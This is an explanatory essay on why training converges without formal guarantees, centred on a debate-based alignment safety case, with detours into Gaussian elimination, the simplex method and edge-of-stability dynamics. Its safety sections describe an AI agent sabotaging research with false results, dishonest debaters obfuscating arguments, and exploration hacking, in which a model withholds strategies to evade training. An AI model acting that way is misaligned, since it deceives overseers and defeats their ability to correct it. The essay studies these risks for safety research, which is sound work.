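# When formal guarantees fail but training seems to converge anyway

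## The question and a safety argument that turns on it

Training an AI system means adjusting a large set of numbers, its parameters, until the system behaves the way its developers want. A large language model has billions of parameters, and nobody sets them by hand. The developers choose a loss, a single number that measures how badly the system does on some data, and leave it to an algorithm to bring the loss down in small steps. The usual algorithm is gradient descent. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter, and every step moves each parameter a little way downhill:

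$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the parameters after $t$ steps, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the step size. Developers mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it, which estimates the slopes from a small random batch of data at each step. A training run is the whole process, from the starting parameters to the finished system.

Reinforcement learning uses the same machinery when there are no correct answers to train on. The system acts and receives a reward (a number that scores what it did), and the algorithm shifts the parameters to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The system's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training gets harder when the reward comes from beating a second system that is also learning, because each side's best policy keeps changing as the other improves.

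Whether gradient descent reaches a good solution is a mathematical question, and in simple cases it has an answer. Take a single parameter $w$ and the loss $(w-3)^2$, which is lowest at $w=3$. The slope is $2(w-3)$, so each step with step size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from 3 by $1-2\eta$. With a step size of 0.1, the parameter goes from 0 to 0.6 to 1.08 and on towards 3, and the distance shrinks by a fifth each time. With a step size above 1, it overshoots by more at every step. For this loss, any step size between 0 and 1 leads to the best solution from any starting point. This is a simple example of a convergence guarantee, a theorem that a stated algorithm reaches a stated kind of solution on a stated class of problems.

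Theorems like this exist for SGD on convex losses, which are bowl-shaped like the one above. But the models people use today are usually outside that setting, as Pfau (2025) pointed out in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*. So practitioners look at the loss curve and call a run converged when the loss is hardly dropping anymore. Empirical convergence means that measured quantities such as loss or reward settle in actual runs, whether or not a theorem covers those runs.

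Training often converges without a formal guarantee, and theory does not fully explain why. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, a write-up of a 2025 keynote by Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, notes that a complexity theorist's picture of machine learning might capture which problems are tractable and still leave out why non-convex optimisation works in practice. For most purposes this gap doesn't matter. If a translation model translates well, its owners can use it without knowing why training went well. The gap matters when somebody argues that a system is safe and gives the convergence of its training as one of the reasons.

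### Safety cases

A safety case, a standard format in engineering, is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and the practice has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Interest in safety cases for the most capable AI systems grew rapidly in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks.

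One common notation for safety arguments has four kinds of parts. Claims are statements about the system. Arguments link a claim to its support, for instance by splitting it into subclaims or replacing it with a claim that is easier to defend. Evidence, such as test results, proofs or expert surveys, supports the lowest-level claims. Defeaters are specific reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. For example, an engineer might split the claim that a lift will not fall into two subclaims: the cable will hold, and the brake will catch the car if the cable snaps. The evidence for the first subclaim is a load test. A defeater would be that the test used a new cable, while the one in the shaft is twenty years old.

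Even a good safety case leaves some doubt, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) is largely about how to judge the amount. An unresolved defeater does not invalidate a case either. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) has a table of defeaters for a worked example and treats the unresolved ones as markers of where more evidence or argument is needed. But according to the table, better evidence cannot settle one of them, the possibility that continued use of an AI agent may change how employees behave in unforeseeable ways.

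### Training by debate

Most safety cases for AI so far have leaned on test results. The exception is *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, which puts theory about training at the centre. It is the running example from here on. The sketch describes an AI agent inside an AI company, working in a sealed-off datacentre on research tasks that would take a person one to three weeks. The agent is somewhat better than its overseers at this work. It might sabotage the research by returning false results, and the overseers might be unable to tell.

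Debate is a way to train such a system when people cannot grade its answers directly. Two copies of a model argue over an answer, a human judge (or a model that simulates one) decides a narrow point at the end, and the verdict sets the reward. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One debater writes a large code change. The other claims that a certain function returns a wrong value, then narrows the dispute to one library call, and then to which version of the library is installed. The judge checks the version number without having to understand the rest.

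A known weakness of the older forms of debate is that a dishonest debater can split a false claim into many parts so that everyone knows one part is wrong but nobody can find out which. The honest side then loses because it cannot name the flaw. The standard example is a large number that is the product of two big primes. The dishonest side claims that the number is prime, cuts the range of possible factors into intervals, and claims that no interval contains a factor. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but pointing to an interval that contains a factor means factoring the number, which may be infeasible.

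The sketch therefore uses a newer version, prover-estimator debate. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and the estimator only has to assign each a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim to pursue and earns reward by showing that the estimator's probability was too high or too low. If one interval in a hundred is bad and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each a 1% chance of being bad, and the prover has almost nothing to exploit.

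The safety case then rests on four key claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent answers wrongly in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during deployment, because training continues online.
4. At that error rate, the agent cannot do unacceptable damage in its setting.

An equilibrium here is a pair of policies where neither debater could raise its expected payoff by switching to another policy. The safety argument uses a proof to show what training would yield if it went far enough, and needs separate evidence that the actual run got there. Buhl and colleagues call this type of argument an asymptotic guarantee. Pfau describes it as a middle ground between testing alone, which cannot cover every case in advance, and a full proof about the finished model, which looks out of reach. UK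 AISI similarly describes the wider programme as combining theory about training equilibria with evidence about training results.

### Has training reached the equilibrium?

Everything in the middle ground depends on the first key claim (C2.1 in the sketch). It has three subclaims: an efficient pair of models in approximate global equilibrium exists (C3.1), training has converged to a local equilibrium (C3.2), and that local equilibrium is approximately the global one (C3.3). In a local equilibrium, no small change of policy helps either side, though a very different policy might.

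The sketch calls for a proof (evidence box E4.1) of the existence claim, C3.1, which is the best supported of the three subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's payoff low unless its answers are correct, and that this estimator needs only limited extra computation. The bound on the estimator's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per step, so that number has to stay small and fixed. Like other evidence, a proof has to be checked. The first version of this one had an error in the main theorem, which three of the co-authors found and repaired, and the corrected paper dates from July 2026.

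A winning strategy for the honest side can also exist without training being able to find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) criticizes earlier theory for overlooking this. In its model, the debaters do not know the judge's rule and have to learn it from verdicts. The paper constructs cases where opposing debaters can never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Learning may be easier in real debates, but these cases show that C3.1 does not support C3.3 by itself.

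The sketch covers the convergence claim, C3.2, in two sentences. The evidence (E4.2) would be that further training brings diminishing returns and that the outputs look at least roughly reasonable. This is ordinary empirical convergence, and most machine-learning teams would accept it without question.

*PokaiTrainer* (2026), a self-play system for competitive Pokémon, shows what such a plateau looks like. After 32 rounds of training, eight more rounds produced an agent that won 50.8% of 1,024 games against the round-32 version, which is about even. A variant that used more compute reached 54.5% in one round but stayed at 49–51% in three others. By the sketch's standard, training had about converged. Yet the network still overestimated its early-game positions, and neither more rounds nor deeper search fixed that. The paper also says that testing whether the agent is at equilibrium requires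 an opponent that adapts to it, so playing against the previous version is not enough.

The theory also requires far more than a flat curve. The theorem that links equilibrium to correct answers needs each debater's policy to be within $\epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of the best available payoff, where $\rho$ measures how sensitive the argument is to small errors and $d$ is the depth of the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example with $\rho = 4$. With a depth of 3 and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the theorem gives at least 95% correct answers if neither side could gain more than about 0.00004 by changing its policy, in a game where the payoff from a single round can be as high as 1. A thousand games are too few to detect a gap that small. The condition is sufficient and perhaps not necessary, so a looser equilibrium may well be honest too, but the theorem would not be evidence for that.

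One reader raised the opposite worry in the comments on the version UK AISI posted online, expecting that more reinforcement learning would always keep improving the debaters. Performance would then never level off, and developers would need some other way to decide when play is good enough to bring out what the model knows.

The step from local to global, C3.3, is where the sketch is thinnest. It breaks into three further claims.

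The first claim is that training can find the equilibrium in a realistic time (C4.1). The evidence (E5.1) is that a computer can quickly solve games of this type when they are tabular, meaning small enough to list every situation in a table. Buhl and colleagues call this evidence weak and note that debate is not tabular. A defeater for the claim is that a model may know something through rules of thumb that would take an enormous tree of arguments to spell out.

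The next claim (C4.2) is that the main way to miss the equilibrium is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it does not want humans to know about. The evidence box for this claim (E5.2) is blank, and the authors say the claim is mostly a hunch. They list as a defeater the possibility that SGD gets stuck in a local minimum, and admit that they have no good evidence against it. This is the same worry about non-convex training that was raised at the start of this subject.

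Finally, the safety argument has to rule out exploration hacking itself (C4.3). The sketch requires "exploration guarantees" (E5.3), evidence that the model is not missing out on high reward from strategies it hasn't tried. Nobody knows how to get robust guarantees. One proposal is to freeze the prover and keep training the estimator against it. If the prover's reward stays high, the prover was probably not holding back. Early experimental signs are poor. In *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), small models trained on prover-estimator debate settled on degenerate strategies.

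Buhl and colleagues acknowledge all this, and they do not think anyone can currently make a strong alignment argument from the sketch. Irving was still as doubtful in the summer of 2026, when he told 80,000 Hours that nobody can yet write down a proof, even in a toy setting, that this family of oversight methods would work for a system with superhuman heuristics.

### The argument from successful runs

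With no convergence guarantee for the debate game and several empty boxes, one might rely on experience instead. SGD usually works even though no theorem covers most of its uses, so one might expect it to work here too. The argument from successful runs is that because a method has settled on good solutions in past runs, it will do so, or has done so, in the run that matters. This inference is reasonable in much of engineering, but it needs five premises.

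1. What settled is what the safety claim is about. *ABIDES-MARL* (2025), which trains trading agents in a simulated market, is careful on this point. When the parameters stop moving, the learning algorithm has come to rest, and that does not show that the agents have reached a Nash equilibrium, where no agent could gain by changing its policy alone. In the debate case the reward settles, while the safety claim concerns honest answers.
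2. The observed runs are a fair sample of what the method produces. Teams restart runs that blow up and adjust the settings until the curve looks right. The runs that outsiders hear about may be the survivors.
3. The run relied on resembles the observed ones. Most debate experiments before the sketch used a single reading-comprehension dataset and shallow debates. The sketch is about an agent that does weeks of research better than its overseers.
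4. The trained system does not shape the evidence. A lift cable cannot behave well for the load test and badly afterwards. A model that hacks its exploration could produce the same flat reward curve as one that has honestly run out of better strategies.
5. There are enough runs for the confidence needed. Twenty good runs are plenty for choosing an optimiser. They are very little for a claim that failure is a one-in-ten-thousand event.

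Simply collecting more runs helps only with the last of these. If a thousand extra runs all record debate reward, a developer still can't tell from them whether the reward tracks honesty, and a thousand runs with weak models may be of little use in predicting what a strong one would do.

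## What a convergence theorem promises and how a training run can fall outside it

When a training method has no convergence guarantee, the only evidence that it will converge comes from past runs. How much those runs need to show depends on what is missing, and people use "no guarantee" for several different situations. The easiest way to tell them apart is to start with a method that has a guarantee.

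### Gradient descent in a bowl

The bowl $(w-3)^2$, where any step size between 0 and 1 works, is one case of a general rule. Texts on optimisation usually write $f$ for the loss and $L$ for the curvature, which is how fast the slope changes as $w$ moves. On the loss $f(w)=\frac{L}{2}w^2$, which is lowest at $w=0$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error by $1-\eta L$. The error shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, so the step size $\eta$ must be between 0 and $2/L$.

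Suppose the curvature is 10, which puts the step size limit at 0.2. With a step size of 0.15, each step multiplies the error by −0.5, so the parameter goes from 1 to −0.5 to 0.25 to −0.125. It crosses the minimum at every step but still converges. With a step size of 0.21, only 5% above the limit, each step multiplies the error by −1.1, and after 50 steps the error is 117 times as large as at the start.

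With many parameters, the curvature differs by direction, and the step-size limit depends on the largest curvature, or sharpness. If a bowl has curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in another, the step size has to stay below 0.02. At 0.01, gradient descent removes the error in the steep direction in a single step. In the flat direction it removes only 1% of the remaining error per step, so it needs 459 steps to reduce the error to a hundredth of its initial value.

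Most losses are not quadratic. The standard result for the general case is the descent lemma. It applies to smooth losses, meaning that the gradient changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance moved:

$$f\big(w-\eta\nabla f(w)\big)\;\le\; f(w)-\eta\Big(1-\frac{\eta L}{2}\Big)\,\|\nabla f(w)\|^2$$

If the slope stayed constant along the step, the loss would drop by $\eta\|\nabla f(w)\|^2$. The slope does change, but with curvature of at most $L$, this reduces the drop by at most $\frac{L\eta^2}{2}\|\nabla f(w)\|^2$. The loss therefore still falls whenever the step size $\eta$ is below $2/L$ and the gradient is not zero.

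A convergence theorem follows almost at once. With a step size of $1/L$, every step lowers the loss by at least $\|\nabla f\|^2/2L$. If the loss has a floor $f^*$, it can't keep dropping by large amounts, so the gradient has to get small. Within $T$ steps there must be one where

$$\|\nabla f\|^2\le \frac{2L\,(f(w_0)-f^*)}{T}$$

For instance, if the curvature never exceeds 100 and the loss starts 2 above its floor, then the gradient's length is 0.2 or less at some point in 10,000 steps.

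Every convergence theorem has the same five parts, and it helps to put these two next to each other.

| Part | Quadratic bowl | Any smooth loss |
|---|---|---|
| Problem class | $\frac{L}{2}w^2$ | gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and the loss has a floor |
| Algorithm | gradient descent, fixed step size below $2/L$ | gradient descent, step size $1/L$ |
| Sense of convergence | the parameter approaches a point | the gradient is small at some step |
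| Rate | error shrinks by a fixed factor per step | four times the steps for half the gradient |
| Kind of solution | global minimum | stationary point |

The theorem for smooth losses covers far more problems but guarantees much less about each. A stationary point is any setting of the parameters where the gradient is zero, and the loss there need not be low. For example, the loss $x^2+(y^2-1)^2$ has a minimum value of zero, at $x=0$, $y=1$ and at $x=0$, $y=-1$. If gradient descent starts from $x=1$, $y=0$, the slope in the $y$ direction is zero, so it converges to $x=0$, $y=0$, where the loss is 1. The theorem holds for this run even though the final loss is well above the minimum.

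### Things people mean by "converged"

"Converged" most commonly means that the loss has gone flat, which can happen while the parameter is still moving. On the quadratic bowl with curvature 10 and a step size of exactly 0.2, each step multiplies the parameter by −1, so a parameter that starts at 1 jumps between 1 and −1 forever. The loss is 5 at every step, and the gradient always has length 10. The average of the iterates (the successive values of the parameter) does settle on 0, the best solution, but a developer who stops the run and uses the latest parameter gets 1 or −1.

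A small gradient also does not mean that the parameters will converge. On the loss $e^{-w}$, gradient descent with step size 1 brings the loss and the gradient arbitrarily close to zero, but the parameter keeps growing, to about 7 after a thousand steps and 14 after a million. Losses with this shape are common when a classifier can separate its training data perfectly.

Conversely, parameters can seem to have stopped before they reach a minimum. For example, the loss $w^8$ is below 0.0001 at $w=0.3$ and its gradient is below 0.002, so gradient descent hardly moves, yet the minimum is 0.3 away. Hosseini (2026) notes in *U-Examples*, a survey of problems that cause difficulty for optimisation methods, that a flat bottom makes the loss a poor measure of progress towards the solution. Whether the remaining distance matters depends on what the user wants, and $w=0.3$ is fine if they want a low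 loss.

With two learners, "converged" may mean that they have reached an equilibrium, but the loss curve can be flat even when they haven't. Suppose two programs play rock-paper-scissors and each always picks the move that would have beaten the other's last one. If both start with rock, both play paper next, then scissors, then rock again. Every round is a draw, so the reward stays at zero, which is also what each program would average at equilibrium. Over time each program plays each move a third of the time, which matches the equilibrium strategy. But each program's next move is always predictable, so an opponent who knew the pattern would win every round. To play the average strategy, a developer would have to save all the versions and draw one at random for each game. Averaging the parameters of neural networks doesn't average their behaviour.

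Finally, people may only want the model's behaviour to be stable. Parameters can move a lot without affecting behaviour. For example, if a network multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves its output unchanged. Behaviour can also change while the usual curves stay flat. Suppose a model answers 90% of 10,000 test questions correctly and further training flips its answers on ten of them. Its score moves by at most 0.1 percentage points, well below the sampling error of 0.3 points. The change still matters a great deal if those ten questions are the ones where the model could sabotage something.

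### Five situations with no guarantee

Sometimes nobody has proved anything either way. An example is the least supported claim in the debate safety case, that the local equilibrium found by training is approximately the global one. Theory then gives no reason to expect success or failure in a given run, so all the evidence has to come from runs or from rough arguments about why this run should resemble others.

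In other cases a theorem exists, but the run doesn't meet its assumptions. This takes away a reason for confidence, but the run may still go well, because most such assumptions are sufficient and not necessary. Hosseini has a nice example, a bowl with ripples so fine that they barely affect its height. With one of the settings in the survey, the ripples raise the largest curvature from 1 to 17. The descent lemma then calls for a step size below about 0.12, and at the standard $1/L$ gradient descent takes 114 steps to get within a thousandth of the minimum. A step size of 1, more than eight times the limit, gets there in one step. It may never come to rest among the ripples, but it doesn't leave the neighbourhood either. On the smooth quadratic the same limit is exact and crossing it is fatal, so it is worth asking of any unmet assumption whether it was necessary. (Deep networks often train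 at the limit or past it.)

A theorem can also apply in full but be too weak to help. Suppose a run has curvature up to 1,000 and its loss starts 10 above the lowest possible value. After 10,000 steps, the theorem for smooth losses guarantees that the gradient had a length of at most about 1.4 at some step. If the gradient had length 1 at the start, the run met that guarantee before any training. The run may do far better, but the bound gives the developer no reason to expect it.

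Other theorems describe an idealised algorithm. Many results on SGD concern the average of the iterates or assume step sizes that shrink on a set schedule, but practitioners often neither average the iterates nor follow such a schedule. The bouncing parameter above shows that the average can be perfect while the last iterate is useless. To use such a theorem, a developer must also argue that the differences are harmless. Sometimes they are the reason the method works, as with the simplex method below.

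In the last situation, somebody has found a problem on which the method fails, or proved that every method of its type fails on some problem. The debates that Lechner and colleagues constructed, in which opposing debaters can never learn the right answers, are an example. A counterexample rules out a guarantee for the whole class of problems, but the problem in a particular training run may or may not resemble it. To judge that, one has to know how common the bad problems are and whether anything steers the method towards them. Two much older algorithms have had known counterexamples for over half a century, and people rely on both every day.

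### Gaussian elimination

Gaussian elimination is the schoolbook way to solve $n$ equations with $n$ unknowns. One subtracts multiples of an equation from the others to eliminate an unknown, repeats this until only one unknown is left, and works backwards. The method is exact on paper, but computers round numbers to about 16 digits, and the rounding errors become serious if the numbers get very large along the way. The usual precaution is partial pivoting, which means swapping in the row with the largest entry in a column before clearing that column. The standard solvers in Matlab, Julia and Python all use this method.

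James Wilkinson showed in 1961 that the accuracy of elimination depends on the growth factor, the largest number that appears during elimination divided by the largest one in the original equations. With partial pivoting, each step at most doubles the largest entry, so the growth factor is at most $2^{n-1}$. Wilkinson also found a matrix of coefficients that reaches this bound. It has 1s on the diagonal and in the last column, −1s below the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the 4×4 case, the last column starts as 1, 1, 1, 1. Adding the first row to the others clears the first column and changes the last column to 1, 2, 2, 2. The next two steps change it to 1, 2, 4, 4 and then 1, 2, 4, 8.

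For a 100×100 matrix, the same doubling gives a growth factor of about $6\times10^{29}$. In *Numerical Stability in Gaussian Elimination*, Urschel ran this case in Julia with a solution chosen in advance. The computed answer had an error of 186%, whereas setting every unknown to zero would have given an error of 100%. The solution was not sensitive to small changes in the equations, and the software gave no warning.

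Gaussian elimination with partial pivoting still works in practice. *Instability of Gaussian elimination is exponentially rare (proof of partial result)* (Trefethen, 2026) reports that people have solved trillions of systems with it over six decades, and Trefethen knows of only three reports of instability in natural problems. Two of them, recounted in MathWorks' *gaussian elimination with partial pivoting* (2014), came from Stephen Wright in 1993 and Les Foster in 1994, who each described matrices from actual practice on which the growth is exponential. Wright's arose from a standard way of solving differential equations with conditions at both ends of an interval, and Foster's from an integral equation. Both problems were ordinary and well behaved but produced nearly the same doubling pattern as Wilkinson's matrix, and hardly anyone changed software because of them.

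For decades, nobody knew why the failures are so rare. Trefethen argues that trillions of problems from thousands of applications could have avoided the dangerous region only if it is tiny, so he doesn't believe that the matrices people meet in practice somehow avoid a larger one. The task is then to prove that the region is tiny, and the natural test is a matrix with random entries drawn from a bell curve. In experiments, the growth factor of such matrices is about $\sqrt{n}$. Trefethen conjectured in the 1990s that growth much above $\sqrt{n}$ is extremely rare, and later offered $1,000 for a proof.

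Huang and Tikhomirov (2022) proved in *Average-case analysis of the Gaussian Elimination with Partial Pivoting* that the growth factor is almost always at most some power of $n$, though possibly a large one. In October 2026, Urschel proved the full conjecture in *On the Growth Factor of Random Matrices*. For a typical random system with 10,000 unknowns, the growth factor should be around 100, while the worst case is a number with about 3,000 digits. The theorem is a good explanation of why growth is usually small, but its constants have no stated values and it applies only when $n$ is "large enough", so strictly it gives no failure probability for any particular size.

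A few weeks later, Spielman and Yu (2026) proved a result in the other direction. *Large Growth Happens* shows that the chance of a large growth factor falls much more slowly than exponentially as the factor rises. Many researchers had concluded from experiments that it falls exponentially, and Trefethen and a co-author had written that the experiments "leave little doubt" of it. The difference has no practical importance here. For a system with 1,000 unknowns, the theorem puts the chance of a growth factor above 22,000 at no less than about one in $10^{91,000}$, and Spielman and Yu explicitly don't advise anyone to abandon the method. But the episode shows that a record of success can mislead. The experiments were right about typical matrices but wrong about the extreme ones, which no realistic number of samples would include.

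This would be a strong precedent for trusting other methods without a guarantee if their circumstances were similar, but they mostly aren't.

 

A dishonest debater gains from steering an argument towards the cases the method handles badly, whereas nobody picks matrices to break the solver. The solver's users can also check a doubtful answer by putting it back into the equations, but overseers who can't grade a debater's answers have no such check. The solver's users can also switch to a method with a real guarantee, which takes about twice the arithmetic.

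### The simplex method

A linear program is the problem of finding the best value of some quantity, such as profit, under limits on things like hours and materials, where all the relationships are linear. The allowed solutions form a many-sided shape called a polytope, and if there is a best value, some corner attains it. The simplex method moves along the edges from corner to corner, improving the value with every move, and a pivot rule determines the next corner when there is a choice. With a precaution against looping at a single corner, the method always ends at the global optimum, and the guarantee leaves open only how many moves it takes.

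In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty described a slightly squashed $n$-dimensional cube on which the simplex method's original pivot rule visits all $2^n$ corners. With 50 variables and a million moves per second, that takes 36 years. The optimum is next to the starting corner, so a different first move would reach it immediately. Hosseini therefore reads the example as an easy problem on which the rule moves in the wrong direction. Researchers later found similar examples for almost every rule they analysed. Bach and Huiberts (2025) report in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* that in practice the number of moves grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem.

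Mathematicians first tried to explain this by showing that the simplex method is fast on average on random linear programs. But real linear programs have a lot of structure and look nothing like random ones. *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* (Spielman and Teng, 2001) combines worst-case and average-case analysis. It takes the worst problem an adversary can pick, adds small random noise to every number in it, and averages the running time over the noise. The paper proves that, by this measure, a version of the simplex method takes polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size and of one over the noise level. The usual interpretation is that a little noise destroys the bad cases.

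The original bound was useless as a prediction of running time. It grows like $\sigma^{-30}d^{55}n^{86}$, for $d$ variables, $n$ constraints and noise level $\sigma$. With 100 variables, 200 constraints and noise of 0.01, that is about $10^{368}$, ignoring constants. Later papers gradually reduced it. Bach and Huiberts proved a bound that comes to less than $10^8$ for the same problem, where real solvers would need perhaps a few hundred moves. They also showed that their bound's dependence on the noise is essentially the best possible.

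A deeper objection to smoothed analysis is that its theorem, though correct, describes problems unlike the ones people solve. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection in detail. In most real linear programs, fewer than one in a thousand coefficients are non-zero, but adding noise to every coefficient makes all of them non-zero. If the noise is added only to the non-zero entries, the Klee–Minty cube still defeats one well-known pivot rule. Real coefficients also depend on each other. In one constraint of a standard test problem, random changes of 0.1% to the coefficients make the old solution violate the constraint by 150% on average.

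Bach and colleagues instead model the software as well as the problems. They read the code and manuals of several solvers, talked to developers, and found that every major solver deliberately adds small random changes to the limits and accepts answers that are off by about one part in a million. Textbook descriptions usually leave out such details. By including them and making realistic assumptions about how users scale their problems, they proved a polynomial bound without any noise on the coefficients. The proof still idealises the software by assuming exact arithmetic and a pivot rule that is convenient to analyse.

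The newest result is a much stronger counterexample than the squashed cube. Warren Hirsch conjectured in 1957 that on a polytope with $n$ sides in $d$ dimensions, any corner can be reached from any other in at most $n-d$ moves. Francisco Santos found an exception in 2010, but it exceeded the limit by only about 5%, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. That left open the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that some polynomial bound always holds. It is false too, as Kalai (2026) reported in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. An OpenAI model found the disproof, and the company posted it with a computer-checked proof on 24 November 2026, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*.

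On some polytopes, even the shortest route between two corners is longer than any polynomial bound allows, so no pivot rule can be fast on every linear program from every starting corner. Other methods have solved linear programs in polynomial time for decades, and in the same week OpenAI published an algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps depends only on the numbers of variables and constraints, not on the length of the coefficients. Narrower guarantees still hold for the simplex method. *Polynomial sequences of Simplex pivots on 0/1-polytopes* (2026) gives a polynomial bound for polytopes whose corners have only zeros and ones as coordinates, a class that includes many scheduling and routing problems.

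Solvers were as fast after 24 November as before, and nobody had reason to distrust their answers. When a simplex solver hits a bad case, it keeps running, and the user notices. When it finishes, it can supply a certificate, a second set of numbers, one for each constraint, that anyone can use to verify that no better solution exists. A debate run can look finished before it reaches its equilibrium, and nobody knows how to produce a comparable certificate for a debate run.

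## Gradient descent and Adam on deep networks

By the descent lemma, gradient descent lowers the loss at every step if the step size is below 2 divided by the sharpness. Engineers who train deep networks rarely calculate the sharpness. They try a few step sizes and keep one that works, and that step size is usually not below the limit.

### The edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness throughout training with full-batch gradient descent, which computes the slopes from the whole training set at every step. Hardly anyone trains real systems this way, because each step takes too much computation, but it removes randomness from the run, so if the loss goes up, the step size must be the cause. In the main experiments, the networks learned to classify 5,000 small photographs from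 CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. The team trained eleven kinds of network, each with two losses, and repeated the measurements on other tasks, including training a small language model.

The sharpness tended to rise during training, which Cohen and colleagues call progressive sharpening. In one run the step size was 0.01, so the limit was 200. Once the sharpness passed 200, the parameters started to bounce from side to side along the direction of greatest curvature, a little further each time. After about 215 steps the bounces were wide enough to make the loss jump. In a bowl that steep the bounces would have kept growing, but in the network the loss came down again and kept falling over the long run, with many small rises, while the sharpness hovered around 200. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

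The step size determines the level at which the sharpness settles. When the team cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 mid-run, the sharpness began to rise at once and stopped at about 300.

Staying below the limit is possible but very slow. On VGG, a standard image network, the sharpness climbs from about 6 to 2,228 if the steps are small enough never to cause bouncing. That requires a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, whereas the same network finished training in 329 steps with a step size of 0.16. The textbook rule of setting each step size to 1 divided by the current sharpness lowered the loss at every step, but it performed clearly worse than a fixed step size that often raised the loss.

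This is a more serious problem for the theory than an unmet assumption, because many theorems about gradient descent conclude that the loss falls at every step. In these runs it doesn't, so those theorems can't describe them under any assumptions. With SGD, the sharpness doesn't settle at a level that anyone can calculate in advance, but larger steps still lead to flatter regions.

### Why the bouncing stays bounded

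The descent lemma uses a single bound on the curvature. In a network the curvature changes from place to place, and bouncing turns out to push the parameters towards places where it is lower. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, worked out how. Two parameters are enough to see it, as in this simplified version of an example from Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*:

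$$L(x,s)=\tfrac12\, s\,x^2-0.01\,(x+s)$$

This loss is a valley. The floor runs along $s$, close to $x=0$, and $x$ measures how far the parameters are from the middle. The curvature across the valley is $s$ itself, so the valley gets narrower as $s$ grows, and the floor slopes gently down in the same direction. Gradient descent multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta s$ at each step, apart from a tiny constant push, and changes $s$ like this:

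$$s_{t+1}=s_t+\eta\left(0.01-\frac{x_t^2}{2}\right)$$

With a step size of 0.3, the limit on the curvature is 6.67. Near the valley floor, $x$ is almost zero and the curvature $s$ rises by 0.003 per step, which is progressive sharpening. When $s$ is 6.8, each step multiplies $x$ by −1.04, so the parameters bounce between the walls and climb higher each time. High on the walls, the loss is lower where the valley is wider, so gradient descent also moves the parameters back towards the wider part. This makes $s$ fall once $x$ is more than 0.14 from the middle, where $x^2/2$ exceeds 0.01. At a distance of 0.3, $s$ falls by 0.0105 per step, over three times as fast as it rose. Once $s$ is back below 6.67, the bounces shrink, the parameters sink towards the floor and $s$ rises again.

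Damian and colleagues derived almost the same pair of equations for a general loss. When gradient descent oscillates at a distance $x$, this adds $\tfrac12x^2\nabla S$ to the gradient, where $S$ is the sharpness, so gradient descent lowers the sharpness along with the loss. The standard analysis omits this effect because it drops the cubic term of the loss and treats the curvature as constant.

Damian and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the run stays close to the path that gradient descent would take if something kept it out of regions with sharpness above $2/\eta$. The loss falls steadily along that path, which explains why it falls in the long run. But the theorem covers only a limited number of steps with bouncing in a single direction, and it assumes progressive sharpening without explaining it. They note that the theorem is too weak to prove that a whole run converges.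 *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) rigorously explains why the sharpness ends up just below $2/\eta$, but only for one simple function constructed for the purpose.

### Central flows

Following every bounce is hard, especially when the parameters bounce in several directions at once. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, set themselves an easier task, which was to predict the smoothed path down the middle. Averaged over many steps, the bounces to the left and right cancel, but their squares don't, and what remains is a steady push towards lower sharpness. For one bouncing direction, the central flow is

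$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\left[\nabla L(w)+\tfrac12\,\sigma^2(t)\,\nabla S(w)\right]$$

where $w$ is the smoothed parameters and $\sigma^2$ is the average squared size of the bounces. The paper takes it as an observed fact that the sharpness stays at $2/\eta$, and only one value of $\sigma^2$ keeps it there. In the valley above, that value is 0.02, so the parameters bounce about 0.14 to either side. The bouncing also raises the average loss by $\sigma^2/\eta$, or about 0.07.

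To test these numbers, the team ran gradient descent and the central flow side by side from the same starting point on six kinds of small network. The two generally stayed close, while the path for infinitely small steps drifted far from both. The flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve. In one stretch of training, the parameters bounced erratically in three directions, and the flow still correctly predicted the average size of the bounces in each direction.

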